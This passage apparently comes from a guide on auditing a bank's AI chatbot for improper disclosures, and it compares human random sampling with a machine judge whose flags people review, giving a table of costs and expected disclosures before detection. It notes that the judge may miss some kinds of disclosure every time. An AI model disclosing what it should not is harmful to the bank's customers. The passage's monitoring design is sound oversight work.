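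Sampling can only reveal disclosures after they have happened. If the bank reads 149 of 500,000 conversations, each disclosure has about a 1 in 3,356 chance of being in the sample, so on average 3,356 disclosures will have happened by the time the bank finds one. A higher violation rate makes them happen sooner but doesn't change this average.

A machine judge, with people reading everything it flags, reduces this number considerably. The table assumes that the bank reviews conversations as they come in, that human readers make no mistakes, and that the judge catches 80% of disclosures and wrongly flags 1% of compliant conversations.

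| Conversations reviewed each month | Reviewer | Monthly cost | Average disclosures by the time the bank finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | People | $745 | 3,356 |
| 272 | People | $1,360 | 1,838 |
| 5,000 | Machine judge, people read flags | $500 | 125 |
| All 500,000 | Machine judge, people read flags | $50,000 | 1.25 |

For early warning, the 5,000-conversation plan is cheaper and faster than having people read 149. But the judge might miss certain kinds of disclosure every time, so the bank should also have people read a small random sample of the conversations the judge did not flag.
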